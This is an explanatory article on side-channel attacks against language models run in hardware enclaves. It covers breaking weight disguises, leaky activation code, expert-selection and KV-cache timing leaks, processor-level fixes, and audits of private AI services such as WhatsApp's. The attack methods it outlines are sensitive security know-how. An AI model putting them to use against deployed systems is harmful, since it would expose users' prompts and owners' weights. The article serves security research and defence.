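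Equal work also doesn't guarantee equal time or power, as attacks on Intel's AMX unit and attacks using GPUs' electromagnetic emissions show. An owner who runs a dense model on a whole GPU in confidential mode still has good reason to expect that the host can't follow the arithmetic. That expectation is based on how the computation works, and no one has tested Nvidia's closed-source kernels to check it.

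### Keeping only part of the model in the enclave

According to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an H100 GPU, which has a confidential mode, cost about $30,000 in June 2024, while a fast consumer GPU without one cost less than $2,000. Running a whole network in a CPU enclave can be up to 50 times slower than running it on a GPU. A company that installs its model on customers' devices may therefore want to run most of it on an ordinary GPU and use the enclave only for the parts that have to stay secret.

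The simplest approach is to keep the most sensitive layers in the enclave and run the rest unprotected on the GPU. Li and colleagues tested five versions against an attacker who also had the public model the owner had started from. The attacker's copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made without seeing any of the private weights, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was protected. The approach is weak because training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so no small group of layers contains everything worth protecting.

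Li and colleagues propose splitting the model before training. The GPU gets the public model unchanged, and the owner trains small additional pieces that stay in the enclave. They report that this protects the model as well as putting the whole model in the enclave would, with about a tenth of the computation. The GPU never holds any private weights, disguised or not.

### Why disguised weights are easy to recognize

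Other designs send the GPU all the large weight matrices but disguise them first. For a weight matrix W and input X, the enclave might shuffle the columns of W and multiply each by a secret number. The GPU multiplies X by the disguised matrix, and the enclave then restores the column order of the result and divides out the secret numbers. Restoring the result takes the enclave far less work than multiplying X by W would.

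But shuffling and scaling don't change the direction of a column. Suppose one column of the private model is (3, 4) and the enclave doubles it to (6, 8). The public model that the owner fine-tuned has a similar column, (3.1, 3.9). The cosine of the angle between two columns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is 0.9996, so the attacker can match the two columns wherever the enclave has put the disguised one.

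*Game of Arrows* (2025) used this method to defeat five disguises and recovered private weights with over 98% accuracy. It also proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions:

disguised column = p × w + q × v

Here w is the original column, p and q are secret numbers that differ for each column, and v is a secret direction that all the columns share. Sharing v keeps the enclave's work small, but it also weakens the disguise. If v points straight up, for example, the disguise moves each column up or down by a different amount, and an attacker who ignores height sees the rest of each column changed only in scale.

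In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found the shared direction v from the disguised weights alone, without querying the model. After removing v, they matched at least 99.92% of the columns to the public model, and their rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs. Using many shared directions instead of one makes the rebuilt model a less accurate copy, but gives the enclave more work. With 512 directions, they still matched 99.98% of the columns in one model, although the rebuilt model agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs.

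In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues then broke five published schemes, including ArrowCloak, with a single attack. Their copies of the protected models averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91% for an attacker who had the real weights and 62.5% for one who had only the public model and a little training data. They also propose a stronger disguise, but tested it only against the same attack and don't claim it is secure in general.

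All these attacks on disguised columns start from a public model, so they would not work in this form against a model that was trained from scratch and never released. But the designs are meant for companies that install models on customers' devices, and many of those companies fine-tune public models.

### Why reused noise gave away the key

In the design that Saini and colleagues broke, the enclave adds random noise m to its data a before sending them out, and the GPU multiplies the sum by the weights:

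(a + m) × W = a × W + m × W

The enclave then subtracts m × W to get the answer. Fresh noise hides the data perfectly if the arithmetic is set up correctly, but calculating m × W takes as much work as calculating a × W, which the enclave was meant to avoid. When Saini and colleagues tried this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the first token took 187 seconds. Making the noise by mixing a few patterns prepared in advance reduced this to 3.6 seconds.

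The shortcut leaves far too little randomness. Suppose the enclave has only one pattern, (1, 2, −1), and multiplies it by a new random number each time. The attacker controls what the GPU returns to the enclave, and can use this to make the next step's data all zeros. The enclave then sends out only noise, such as (3, 6, −3), which reveals the pattern. From then on, the attacker can double the first number in any message and subtract the second, which cancels the noise and leaves a combination of the real data.

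With ten patterns, the attacker needs about a dozen such messages to work out every form the noise can take. In the Llama model each message has 14,336 numbers, so filtering out ten patterns leaves nearly all of the data intact. The attacker then sends inputs that are zero except for a single 1 and sees where the 1 ends up. Repeating this for every position reveals the secret order in which the enclave shuffled the weights. Adding more patterns only forces the attacker to collect more messages, and an enclave with 128 MB of memory has room for at most 56 patterns.

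The same shortcut undermines a check that some designs use to detect incorrect results from the GPU. The enclave mixes test inputs with known results into the real data. If it builds all the test inputs from a small fixed set, the host can learn to recognize them, return the correct results for them and tamper with everything else. Saini and colleagues simulated the protocols for both attacks rather than breaking into a commercial product, but the flaw is mathematical and doesn't depend on the hardware.

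CloakLM disguises the layout of the weights instead of their values by scattering them across the GPU's memory. It also limits how much an eavesdropper can copy from the bus. Jain and colleagues aim to slow down someone who taps the hardware or reaches the memory from another machine, a goal they describe as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They trust the operating system and hypervisor of the server that runs the model, so CloakLM does not protect against the malicious host that enclaves are meant to resist.

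## Why does ordinary machine learning code leak?

Ordinary machine learning code leaks because its developers wrote it to be fast, and a program can often save time by doing less work for some inputs than for others. Spielman and colleagues suspect that machine learning developers, unlike cryptographers, have kept these shortcuts because they worry about speed or think less about security.

### What a survey of four frameworks found

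Spielman and colleagues examined how four frameworks compute common activation functions. They traced each function down to the code that does the arithmetic, using a debugger and a disassembler, which turns a compiled program back into readable instructions. They counted a function as safe if its branches and memory accesses did not depend on its input.

In the table, "exponential" means eˣ used directly as an activation function. Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities, which language models use to choose the next token. The labels -O0 and -Os are compiler settings.

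| Framework | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, -O0 | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Microlite in SGX, -Os | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | Safe | Leaks | Safe | Safe |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | Safe | Safe (doubtful) | Safe | Safe |
| PyTorch | Safe | Not applicable | Leaks | Safe only with AVX |

The result for TensorFlow's exponential is doubtful because Spielman and colleagues also write that this function directly calls glibc, the usual standard library on Linux. They describe glibc's exponential as highly dependent on its input, so TensorFlow's function should leak.

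The survey dates from early 2025. A newer release, another compiler or different settings could change any of these results, so an owner has to check the build it deploys.

### Fast exponentials and extra branches

All four frameworks rely on other libraries for basic mathematical functions. PyTorch takes many of them from sleef, TensorFlow from Eigen and DNNL, and TensorFlow Lite from XNN. The frameworks call the standard library for some functions. If a library's exponential function leaks, any activation function that uses it leaks too.

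In PyTorch, whether a function leaks can depend on which library supplies its exponential. Softmax uses sleef's, which normally has no branches that depend on the input, while sigmoid uses glibc's, which has such branches. A developer who calls both functions from Python has no reason to expect this difference.

Frameworks also add their own branches, like those in TensorFlow Microlite's sigmoid code that Spielman and colleagues used to recover weights. When the sum x is below −9, this code returns eˣ instead of calculating 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At −9, the two formulas give 0.00012341 and 0.00012339, so the shortcut saves an addition and a division with almost no loss of accuracy.

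A constant-time exponential would not have stopped that attack. In the survey, the sigmoid in the full TensorFlow Lite is safe, presumably because it uses XNN's version.

### How the compiler and the processor change the result

TensorFlow Microlite computes ReLU with a standard C++ function, max(), which the compiler can translate in two ways.

With -Os, Microlite's default setting, the compiler GCC produced five instructions that run in the same order for every input. One of them is a conditional move, which copies a value only if a comparison had a certain result but counts as one instruction either way. This result was safe "more by accident than by design", according to Spielman and colleagues. With -O0, which turns optimization off, GCC produced a conditional jump instead. One path was then one instruction longer than the other, so a host that single-steps the enclave could learn whether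 the sum was positive.

The compiler may also treat similar lines of source code differently. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) wrote ReLU as an ordinary choice between two values, and its running time on an ARM chip did not depend on the input. When they wrote the upper and lower limits of sigmoid and tanh in the same style, the running time varied with the input.

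They fixed this by selecting the result with bitwise operations. This code kept its structure at three levels of optimization. However, they consider unoptimized builds unsuitable and warn that the compiler may undo the fix if it optimizes the whole program at link time.

A finished program can also contain several versions of the same function. Sleef has a fast version of its exponential function for processors with AVX (instructions that process several numbers at once) and a slower version for other processors. The program chooses between them by running the cpuid instruction, which reports the processor's features.

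An SGX enclave typically has to ask the host which instructions the processor supports. A malicious host could falsely reply that the processor has no AVX, and PyTorch would then run the version of softmax that leaks. Remote attestation would not reveal the deception, because both versions are part of the code that the processor measured. Spielman and colleagues described this attack but did not carry it out. An owner could prevent it by leaving the slower, leaky version out of the build.

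### Why vectorized code is often safe

TensorFlow does well in the survey mainly because Eigen uses vectorized code, in which one instruction works on several numbers at once. An AVX instruction can process eight 32-bit numbers.

Suppose one of the eight numbers is large enough to make the exponential overflow. The program can't return early for that number without abandoning the other seven. It usually does the full calculation for all eight and then replaces the results that need special treatment, so every input leads to the same instructions and memory accesses.

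The developers chose this method for speed, and the protection is a side effect. A later version could, for example, add a shortcut for when all eight numbers are zero, and nobody testing only speed and accuracy would notice the new leak.

### When the same instruction takes longer

Vectorized code can still leak information through timing, because some instructions take longer for some numbers. The best-known case involves subnormal numbers, which are extremely close to zero (smaller than about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude for 32-bit floating-point numbers). Processors store them in a special format, and many take longer to calculate with them.

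Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured this on several Intel and AMD processors in *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (2015). On a Core i7, the same multiplication instruction took 4 cycles when both inputs were normal and over 200 when one was subnormal. It was also slow when two normal inputs produced a subnormal result.

This second effect can reveal a weight even in code without branches. Suppose an attacker gradually shrinks an input, and multiplying it by a hidden weight becomes slow once the input falls below 2.36 × 10⁻³⁸. The slowdown means the product has just fallen below 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, so the size of the weight is 1.18 / 2.36 = 0.5.

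It is hard to time a single multiplication this precisely, but a loop that repeats the slow operation makes the delay easier to detect. Spielman and colleagues cite an attack by Gongye, Fei and Wahl that can recover a whole model from such delays in certain cases. It requires precise timings for each layer, and Gongye, Fei and Wahl did not say whether it works on real machine learning libraries. *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) describes another timing attack that needs only software, on networks whose weights have just two possible values.

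Programs can tell many processors to treat subnormal numbers as zero. This removed the delays on every processor that Andrysco and colleagues tested, but only for the newer of the two sets of Intel floating-point instructions they examined. Other timing differences remain. Kohlbrenner and Shacham, in *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels* (2017), found other groups of numbers that made instructions faster or slower, and the groups varied between processors.

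Intel offers a mode that guarantees that the timing of certain instructions does not depend on the data. According to the conference slides *Let’s DOIT*, the guarantee excludes floating-point operations, which make up most of the arithmetic in many neural networks. Even the comparison instruction in the safe version of ReLU might take longer for some inputs than for others.

### Programs that skip work on purpose

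Developers can remove the leaks described so far by rewriting individual functions. Other leaks arise because the program is designed to save time by doing different work for different data. For example, some programs skip inactive neurons, which let Jo and colleagues recover prompts and replies.

Training programs leak too. *MammothDP* (2026) examines a program that trains decision trees on private records. The program calculates each leaf's value by reading only the records that belong to that leaf. A host that observes these accesses learns which leaf each record belongs to, and therefore the range within which some of the person's details fall.

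The program also adds random noise to its results to protect the people in the data. Standard noise generators may branch or look up a table entry depending on the number they draw. A host that works out this number can subtract the noise.

### Which experts did the model use?

DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, has 64 blocks of weights, called experts, in each of 26 layers. It uses only six per layer for each token, which reduces computation by about 85%. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's replies when it ran on a CPU and 82.5% on a GPU.

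In the CPU attack, a program on the same machine pushed the first page of every expert out of memory and waited for the model to produce a token. It then measured how long each page took to load. The pages that loaded quickly belonged to experts the model had just used. A classifier trained on known text converted the pattern of experts into a token.

Prompts are harder to recover because the model processes all their tokens together, and the attacker sees only how many tokens each expert received. When the prompts followed a fixed template, a classifier could use these counts to identify a patient's illness from a list of 116 with 99.8% accuracy. For free-form prompts, the accuracy was 56.5% to 68.8%, even when Ding and colleagues gave the classifier the exact counts.

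How much of a reply an attacker can recover also depends on the data used to train the attacker's classifier. Ding and colleagues tested this using exact records of which experts the model used. A classifier trained on medical text recovered 67.8% of the tokens in replies to general prompts, compared with 93.6% for one trained on similar replies.

The attacker in this study shared memory pages with the model, which an enclave would not allow. The host of an enclave could watch page faults instead, although Ding and colleagues did not test this. Each expert has about 8.65 million weights, which fill more than 4,000 pages at 16 bits per weight, so the host could tell which expert the model was using from the page numbers alone.

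*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) examined how much text an attacker could recover from a complete record of which experts the model chose. The experiments used gpt-oss-20b, which chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 from 32, so each layer can reveal up to about 15 bits per token.

The choices in different layers are related, and some are much more common than others. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that all 24 layers together reveal at most 206 bits, while identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only about 18 bits. From records of these choices, they recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. They assumed that the attacker already had the complete record, and they did not test longer passages systematically.

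An owner can hide how many tokens each expert receives by adding dummy tokens as padding. *CipherGenome* (2026), a study of a model for DNA sequences, used these counts to identify which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% by chance. Padding that revealed only one number per layer reduced the accuracy to 8.9%, but the model had to process 1.38 times as many tokens. Removing the leak completely took 2.71 times as much processing as running without padding.

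Padding may also not be enough if the experts differ in size. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes a timing attack on Intel's AMX unit that identified which of two experts a model had used. The attack was always right when one expert had 24 layers and the other had 16 or fewer.

### Has someone already sent this prompt?

For every token, a language model calculates two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which it uses to relate later tokens to that one. The server stores them in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Many servers also reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among the services that do this, along with the widely used server program vLLM.

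If different users share the cache, one can find out what another has sent. Suppose a doctor has asked about "a 52-year-old patient with HIV". An attacker sends "a 52-year-old patient with" followed by various diagnoses and times how long the model takes to start each reply. The reply to the "HIV" version starts sooner because the server has already processed those words. Caches often store tokens in blocks, so the attacker may have to guess several tokens at once.

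*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) credits Song and colleagues with the first such attack, which reconstructed tokens from vLLM's shared cache in 2024. The leak also exists in commercial services. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) measured their response times. According to *Mirage* (2026), it showed that an outsider can tell when a service reuses part of an earlier prompt.

Encrypting the server's memory doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only has to time replies to its own prompts. The owner can give each user a separate cache, which stops one user from learning about another this way. But the server then has to process text shared by many users' prompts, such as a long set of standard instructions, separately for each user.

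### How many guesses were right?

With speculative decoding, the large model may accept several drafted tokens in one round. If the server sends them together, the size of each encrypted packet shows roughly how many drafted tokens the model accepted. An easy phrase may produce one packet of four tokens, while an unusual name may produce several packets of one token each.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used these sizes to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. On a vLLM server using the EAGLE drafting method, they were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Their accuracy fell to 24% when they raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random.

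The attack matters for enclaves because the host can record packet sizes without examining the enclave's memory. But the attacker must know the possible questions and record the model's answers to them in advance. When Wei and colleagues had only similar questions to practise on, they identified the disease or symptoms 20% to 40% of the time.

The server can hide some of the pattern by sending tokens from several rounds together, which reduced the attack's accuracy by up to half. Padding every packet to the same size reduced accuracy by 98% but made the contents of each packet 230 times as large.

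## Can processor makers close these channels?

Intel and AMD have closed some of these channels and narrowed others, but neither has stopped the host from tracking an enclave's memory pages and cache lines, the method researchers used to recover users' prompts. Their defenses so far mainly address single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the enclave after every instruction, and the host's ability to read ciphertext on AMD machines.

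### AEX-Notify

A host can single-step an SGX enclave because it can slow down the enclave's next instruction. It clears the "accessed" mark in the page table, which the processor then has to set again. The delay is long enough for an imprecise timer to interrupt exactly that instruction. AEX-Notify, the defense that Constable and colleagues developed with Intel, removes the delay by having the processor run a handler inside the enclave first when the enclave resumes after an interrupt.

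1. The handler decodes the program's next instruction to find out which data it needs. The host can still single-step this part, so Intel made it constant-time.
2. It checks that the pages the instruction needs are accessible, because otherwise the host could make the same instruction fail again and again.
3. It reads those pages repeatedly, which puts them in the cache.
4. Depending on a random bit, it adds a short delay. Then the program continues.

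The next instruction now finishes too quickly for the host to interrupt it reliably. The random delay is also meant to keep the host from telling whether an interrupt arrived during the handler or during the program.

Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) showed in *AEX-NStep* that this second protection fails when hyperthreading is on. Hyperthreading lets two threads share a processor core. The attacker runs a thread beside the enclave and uses performance counters to measure how much the two slow each other down, which reveals whether the handler was running. The attacker also turns off the core's caches to slow the enclave. For instructions that use memory, the program had advanced by exactly one instruction in about 45% of the interrupts that landed after the handler finished.

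The host can then estimate instruction counts by averaging many runs. Using 40 runs for each possible value of a secret bit, Dutly and colleagues guessed the bit correctly about 70% of the time when the two branches differed by one instruction, and 95% when they differed by six. They needed eight hours and about 3.5 million interrupts to recover a six-letter secret from a carelessly written comparison routine. Without AEX-Notify, the same attack takes 73 interrupts and less than a second.

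Averaging works only on secrets that stay the same between runs, as a model's weights do. If the attack on the SGX model had to repeat each of its 24,000 runs 40 times, it would need 960,000 runs, or more than a week at its original pace. This estimate is rough because the paths through the exponential function may differ by more than six instructions, which would reduce the repetitions, but each run would take longer. The original attack also used sequences of exactly 18 instructions to find the layer in the trace. Dutly and colleagues can't get exact counts from a single run, so an attacker would need another way to find the layer.

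An enclave gets this protection only if its developer switches it on, and *Obelix* notes that some older processors don't receive it. Intel already advises turning off hyperthreading because of related flaws. Remote attestation can confirm that hyperthreading is off, but disabling it also slows everything else on the machine.

AEX-Notify does not stop page-fault leaks. Dutly and colleagues used page faults in their own attacks to find where the code they were targeting began and ended. But the handler receives the reason the enclave stopped, so a developer could make it shut the enclave down after too many page faults. According to *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a forum post from the blockchain company Flashbots, this defense fails if the SGX enclave runs inside a virtual machine. The hypervisor can then use its own page tables to cause faults that the handler can't detect.

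### How TDX's single-stepping defense failed twice

Intel built a defense against single-stepping into TDX from the start. Each time the confidential virtual machine stopped, the TDX module checked whether the machine had executed at least two instructions or at least 4,096 timer ticks had passed. If neither was true, the module treated the stop as a possible attack and ran a random number of more instructions, one at a time, before returning control to the host.

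Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, got around the check by slowing the processor down. The timer ticks at a constant rate, but the host can change the speed of the core. Suppose the timer ticks two billion times a second, and entering the virtual machine, executing one instruction and leaving again takes 3,000 core cycles. At 2 GHz that is 3,000 ticks, which triggers the defense, but at 0.8 GHz it is 7,500 ticks, which does not.

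They also found an attack, StumbleStepping, that exploits the defense itself. Every time the module re-enters the virtual machine to run one more instruction, it leaves a trace in the cache. A host can count these traces to learn how many instructions the program has executed. This is weaker than single-stepping, but Spielman and colleagues used instruction counts to recover weights from SGX.

Intel fixed the first flaw in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, but not the second. Its announcement, *TDXDown* (2024), described the single-stepping defense as "defense-in-depth" and instruction counting as outside the defense's scope. Intel gave the first flaw a severity score of 2.5 out of 10 and saw "very little risk in real world environments". It also pointed out that the cryptographic libraries the researchers attacked had flaws of their own. By that standard, the maintainers of a machine learning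 library would also be responsible for fixing its leaky exponential function.

The new version counts instructions with the processor's performance counters, so slowing the core no longer defeats it. In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues bypassed it by exploiting the predictable random number generator that decided how many extra instructions to run. Hornetz and colleagues explain that virtual machines on the same core shared the generator's state. The host could start its own confidential virtual machine on that core, work out the state from that machine's behaviour, and then predict and steer what the defense would do to the victim. Over 99.99% of the attack's steps were accurate, a higher share than with no defense.

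Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, or about 270 instructions a second, so a program of ten million instructions would take over ten hours. Hornetz and colleagues therefore expect a simple time limit to expose the attack. That is convincing when the attacker steps through a whole program, but a host can use page accesses to find the relevant code and step through only that. If one neuron's exponential took 50 instructions, stepping through it would add less than 0.2 seconds to a run, or about 74 minutes over 24,000 runs. Nobody has published such an attack on a neural network in TDX.

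Intel's next fix, in August 2025, corrected a "predictable seed" in TDX's random number generator (Intel, 2025). Intel doesn't name *TDXploit* in the advisory, but it thanks the paper's five authors for reporting the flaw. Owners need at least version 1.5.16 of the TDX module on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, and at least version 2.0.8 on Xeon 6. Intel again rated the severity low, at 3.3.

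None of these fixes affects the attack on the tokenizer, which relied on the TDX module's page-blocking commands instead of single-stepping. Google's first security review of TDX warned in 2023 that a host could misuse these commands, before the reviewers had hardware to test this.

### What AMD hides from the host

On AMD machines, the hypervisor enters the virtual machine directly, without a trusted module that could check how far the program got. Wilke and colleagues could reliably single-step SEV-SNP virtual machines, and *Obelix* reported in 2025 that nobody had proposed a countermeasure for these virtual machines.

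Wilke and colleagues combined single-stepping with a cache attack to recover the key of a disk encrypted with LUKS2, a standard format on Linux, from a single trace. If an owner keeps a model's weights on such a disk, the host already stores the encrypted weights and can use the key to decrypt them all, whatever the size of the model. This is a far more direct route to the weights than measuring neurons. An encryption routine whose memory addresses don't depend on the key should resist this attack, even if the host can single-step the machine.

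AMD has added two relevant features to its Zen 5 processors. One virtualizes the performance counters, so the host can no longer read the virtual machine's activity from them. Sander and colleagues relied on these counters to copy decision trees from an AMD server. But the host can still interrupt the virtual machine and may find another way to tell what each step did. On TDX, where the counters were not available for this purpose, *TDXdown* used the cache to check whether a step had made progress.

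The other feature is ciphertext hiding, which closes the ciphertext side channel. *Heracles* (2025) shows that on machines without it, a host can recover passwords and cryptographic keys by moving encrypted pages to chosen locations and testing guesses about their contents. With ciphertext hiding, the host gets the same value whenever it tries to read the encrypted memory, so it has no ciphertexts to compare. The feature should therefore also stop the attacks that used ciphertexts to produce substitute models and recover users' images.

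The machine's administrator has to turn on ciphertext hiding. AMD's Ashish Kalra wrote the patch that adds it to Linux's hypervisor and left it off by default. Linux 6.18 includes the feature, and its merge request also describes it as opt-in. Since the administrator is the assumed attacker, the model's owner should ask for proof in the attestation report that the feature is on before sending the key to the weights, rather than take the cloud provider's word for it.

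Neither feature addresses leaks through page faults or caches, and researchers keep finding other shared hardware that leaks. One example is the prefetcher, a part of the processor that predicts which data a program will need next. *GhostFetch* describes how a host can use it, over several runs, to learn about branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD responded to that paper in *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack*.

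### Locked pages, separate cache lines and alarms

Hornetz and colleagues propose three kinds of change to the platform. They tested none of them, partly because some would require Intel to alter its processors.

The first change would let a virtual machine lock some of its pages, so that the host could not block or move them while the machine runs. Hosts use the blocking commands to reclaim memory and to move running virtual machines between computers. Many virtual machines never need either, but TDX currently has no way to turn the commands off. The Flashbots post similarly argues that because TDX does not guarantee availability, Intel could let a virtual machine keep its memory even if that slows down others. Locking the pages that contain the vocabulary would remove the page record that the tokenizer attack depends on. Only Intel can make this change, because the processor accepts only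 TDX modules that Intel has signed.

The second change concerns the cache. TDX currently can't keep two cache lines with the same physical address but different encryption keys at the same time, so when the host tries to read an enclave's line, the two conflict, and the host can detect this. The processor could include the key's number in each line's label, which would let both lines stay in the cache, or it could treat every such read by the host as a miss or an error.

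This would stop the two methods that Hornetz and colleagues used to check individual lines, but not every cache attack. In an older method called Prime+Probe, the host fills part of the cache with its own data and later checks which parts of that data the enclave has pushed out. The method only requires the host and enclave to compete for cache space, which separate labels would not prevent. Researchers have used Prime+Probe against both TDX and AMD machines.

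The third proposal is a monitoring program inside the virtual machine that would learn the workload's normal rates of page faults and cache misses and raise an alarm when they change. This would work best against the long preparation for the tokenizer attack, which made the model about ten times slower. The attack on a prompt takes a fraction of a second, so the alarm might come only after the prompt had leaked. An attacker watching selected neurons slows the model by only a few percent, which might also happen on a busy server without an attack.

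The virtual machine would also need a way to respond to an alarm. It could stop, but a false alarm would interrupt the service. Flashbots suggests a handler for TDX, similar to AEX-Notify, that could either load sensitive memory in advance or shut the program down once page faults passed a threshold.

The earlier T-SGX defense shows the risk of depending on one hardware feature. It ran sensitive code inside hardware transactions, so that a page fault cancelled the transaction without notifying the operating system. Intel later disabled these transactions on many processors because of a security flaw, so T-SGX stopped working there. On processors that still have the feature, Hornetz and colleagues used it to spy on the cache.

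### Should Intel and AMD fix the hardware instead?

Intel and AMD are arguably the ones who should close these channels. A change to the processor protects every program, including those whose developers have never heard of side channels, while a change to one library protects only the programs that use it. Existing defenses apply to several of the published attacks.

| Attack | What the host used | Available defense |
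|---|---|---|
| Weights from SGX | Exact instruction counts | AEX-Notify makes counting much slower, if the enclave uses it |
| Decision trees from SEV-SNP | Single-stepping and performance counters | Zen 5 virtualizes the counters but still allows stepping |
| Substitute models from SEV-SNP | Readable ciphertext | Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5, if the host enables it |
| Prompts from TDX | Page blocking and the cache | None |
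| Text from servers that skip inactive neurons | Page faults | None |

The argument for a processor fix is strongest for ciphertext. Ordinary constant-time code doesn't hide repeated values, so a program would have to disguise everything it writes to memory, whereas the processor can block the host's reads. Page blocking is another good candidate because the leak comes from commands that Intel chose to offer. Intel distributed both single-stepping fixes as updates to the TDX module and might be able to restrict these commands the same way.

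Other changes would not protect machines already in use. AMD's bulletin on side channels lists three older lines of EPYC server processors, but AMD offers ciphertext hiding only on Zen 5. New labels for cache lines would require new Intel chips. A company that rents servers can choose recent ones, but one that installs its model on customers' premises has to accept the hardware they own or turn some customers away.

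Shared hardware is a more lasting obstacle. Caches and prefetchers make computers fast by reacting to what programs have just done, and sharing them makes cloud servers cheaper. A processor maker could give each enclave its own caches and cores, but the host could then fit fewer customers on each machine, and it could still block the enclave's memory pages.

Intel and AMD also haven't promised to close these channels, and AMD again placed them out of scope in its reply to Hornetz and colleagues. Even the fixes Intel did make took time. Intel received the *TDXdown* findings in October 2023, and the researchers kept them secret for almost a year while Intel prepared its response.

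Waiting for better hardware is therefore a poor plan for a model's owner. Newer processors and current firmware make several attacks slower or impossible, but the owner also needs software whose page and cache accesses don't depend on the weights or the prompt. Hornetz and colleagues built a replacement for the tokenizer's lookup table that meets this requirement and runs on processors already in use.

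## What do companies that run models in enclaves promise and test?

Apple, Meta and Google promise to keep what users send to their private AI services secret even from the people who run the servers. They have published much less about side channels. Auditors working for Meta warned in 2025 that the tokenizer in its WhatsApp service might leak users' messages. They did not try the attack, and Meta had not fixed the problem when they last checked.

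All three services aim to protect users' data rather than weights. Meta and Google own both the models and the machines, so they don't need to hide the weights from the host. Apple announced in June 2026 that it would run some of its models in Google's data centres, which makes Google the host, but in the announcement it made promises only about user data.

The next table compares the services, based on Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025).

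| Service | Hardware | Side channels | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs, Google's Titan security chip | Apple names them and does not rely on enclaves alone to stop them | All binaries, and live machines in a research mode (both promised in June 2026) |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia H100 GPUs | Meta promises further hardening but left the tokenizer leak open | Enclave images; weights only under a non-disclosure agreement |
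| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP, Google's own AI chips | Google's technical brief does not mention them | Hashes of the binaries, with more access planned |

Hornetz and colleagues describe similar work at other companies: OpenAI has proposed trusted hardware for advanced AI, Anthropic has developed a trusted loader for running models in confidential virtual machines, and Microsoft's Azure offers such machines with H100 GPUs. The researchers write that most deployments of confidential computing leave side channels out of their threat models.

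### How WhatsApp keeps messages from Meta

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, but a language model needs readable text to summarize the chat. Meta therefore sends the messages to enclaves. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises to process messages in an environment where "no one — including Meta and WhatsApp — can access them". A request goes through four steps.

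1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which lets Meta limit the number of requests without learning who sent them.
2. It sends the encrypted request through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay removes the phone's internet address.
3. The phone checks the attestation of the first enclave. It also demands proof that the enclave's measurement appears in a public log that Cloudflare monitors.
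4. The first enclave passes the messages to a second, which runs the model on a GPU. A third enclave checks the model's output.

The relay also limits what an attacker can learn through a side channel. A Meta engineer who read messages from page faults would not learn from the network who had sent them, and could not easily direct a particular person's requests to a machine being observed. The messages may still contain names and other identifying details.

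### What the auditors found

Six Trail of Bits consultants examined the service in February 2025, with access to the source code and to running enclaves. They reported 28 issues and rated eight of them high severity.

Several of the serious flaws would have let an insider read every message without using a side channel. For example, the enclave loaded a configuration file that its measurement did not cover. An insider could have used the file to make the enclave run a malicious program, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The enclaves also turned on Nvidia's confidential mode without checking the GPU's attestation, so an attacker could have connected a device that imitated a protected GPU and recorded the data.

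Meta fixed both flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta resolved 16 issues before launch, partly resolved four and deliberately left open eight of low or informational severity.

One of those eight is the tokenizer. Meta used tiktoken, an open-source tokenizer from OpenAI, and Hess and colleagues identified two steps whose memory accesses depend on the text. Tiktoken first splits the text using a pattern-matching table, then looks up each piece in a hash table. Its hash function doesn't mix in a secret key, as some do, so an observer can much more easily work out which piece was looked up.

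Hess and colleagues recommended three changes:

- Meta could turn off hyperthreading to slow the leak down. It did this on its host machines in response to a related finding.
- It could change the hash function for every message, so that positions learned from one message would be useless for the next. The host might still notice when a message repeats a word.
- It could run the tokenizer on the phone and send only token numbers to the enclave, which would take the leaky lookups out of the host's sight.

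Meta replied that it would follow the research and keep hardening its systems. The auditors last checked its fixes in May 2025, six months before Hornetz and colleagues told Meta about their attack on prompts, so we can't tell from the audit whether Meta has since replaced the tokenizer.

The auditors rated the leak "informational", their label for issues that pose no immediate risk. That rating was defensible in early 2025, when they had no demonstrated attack to cite and had more direct flaws to report, but it is harder to defend now that Hornetz and colleagues have recovered whole prompts from a similar lookup table. However, they attacked llama.cpp on Intel machines and did not test tiktoken or AMD's processors.

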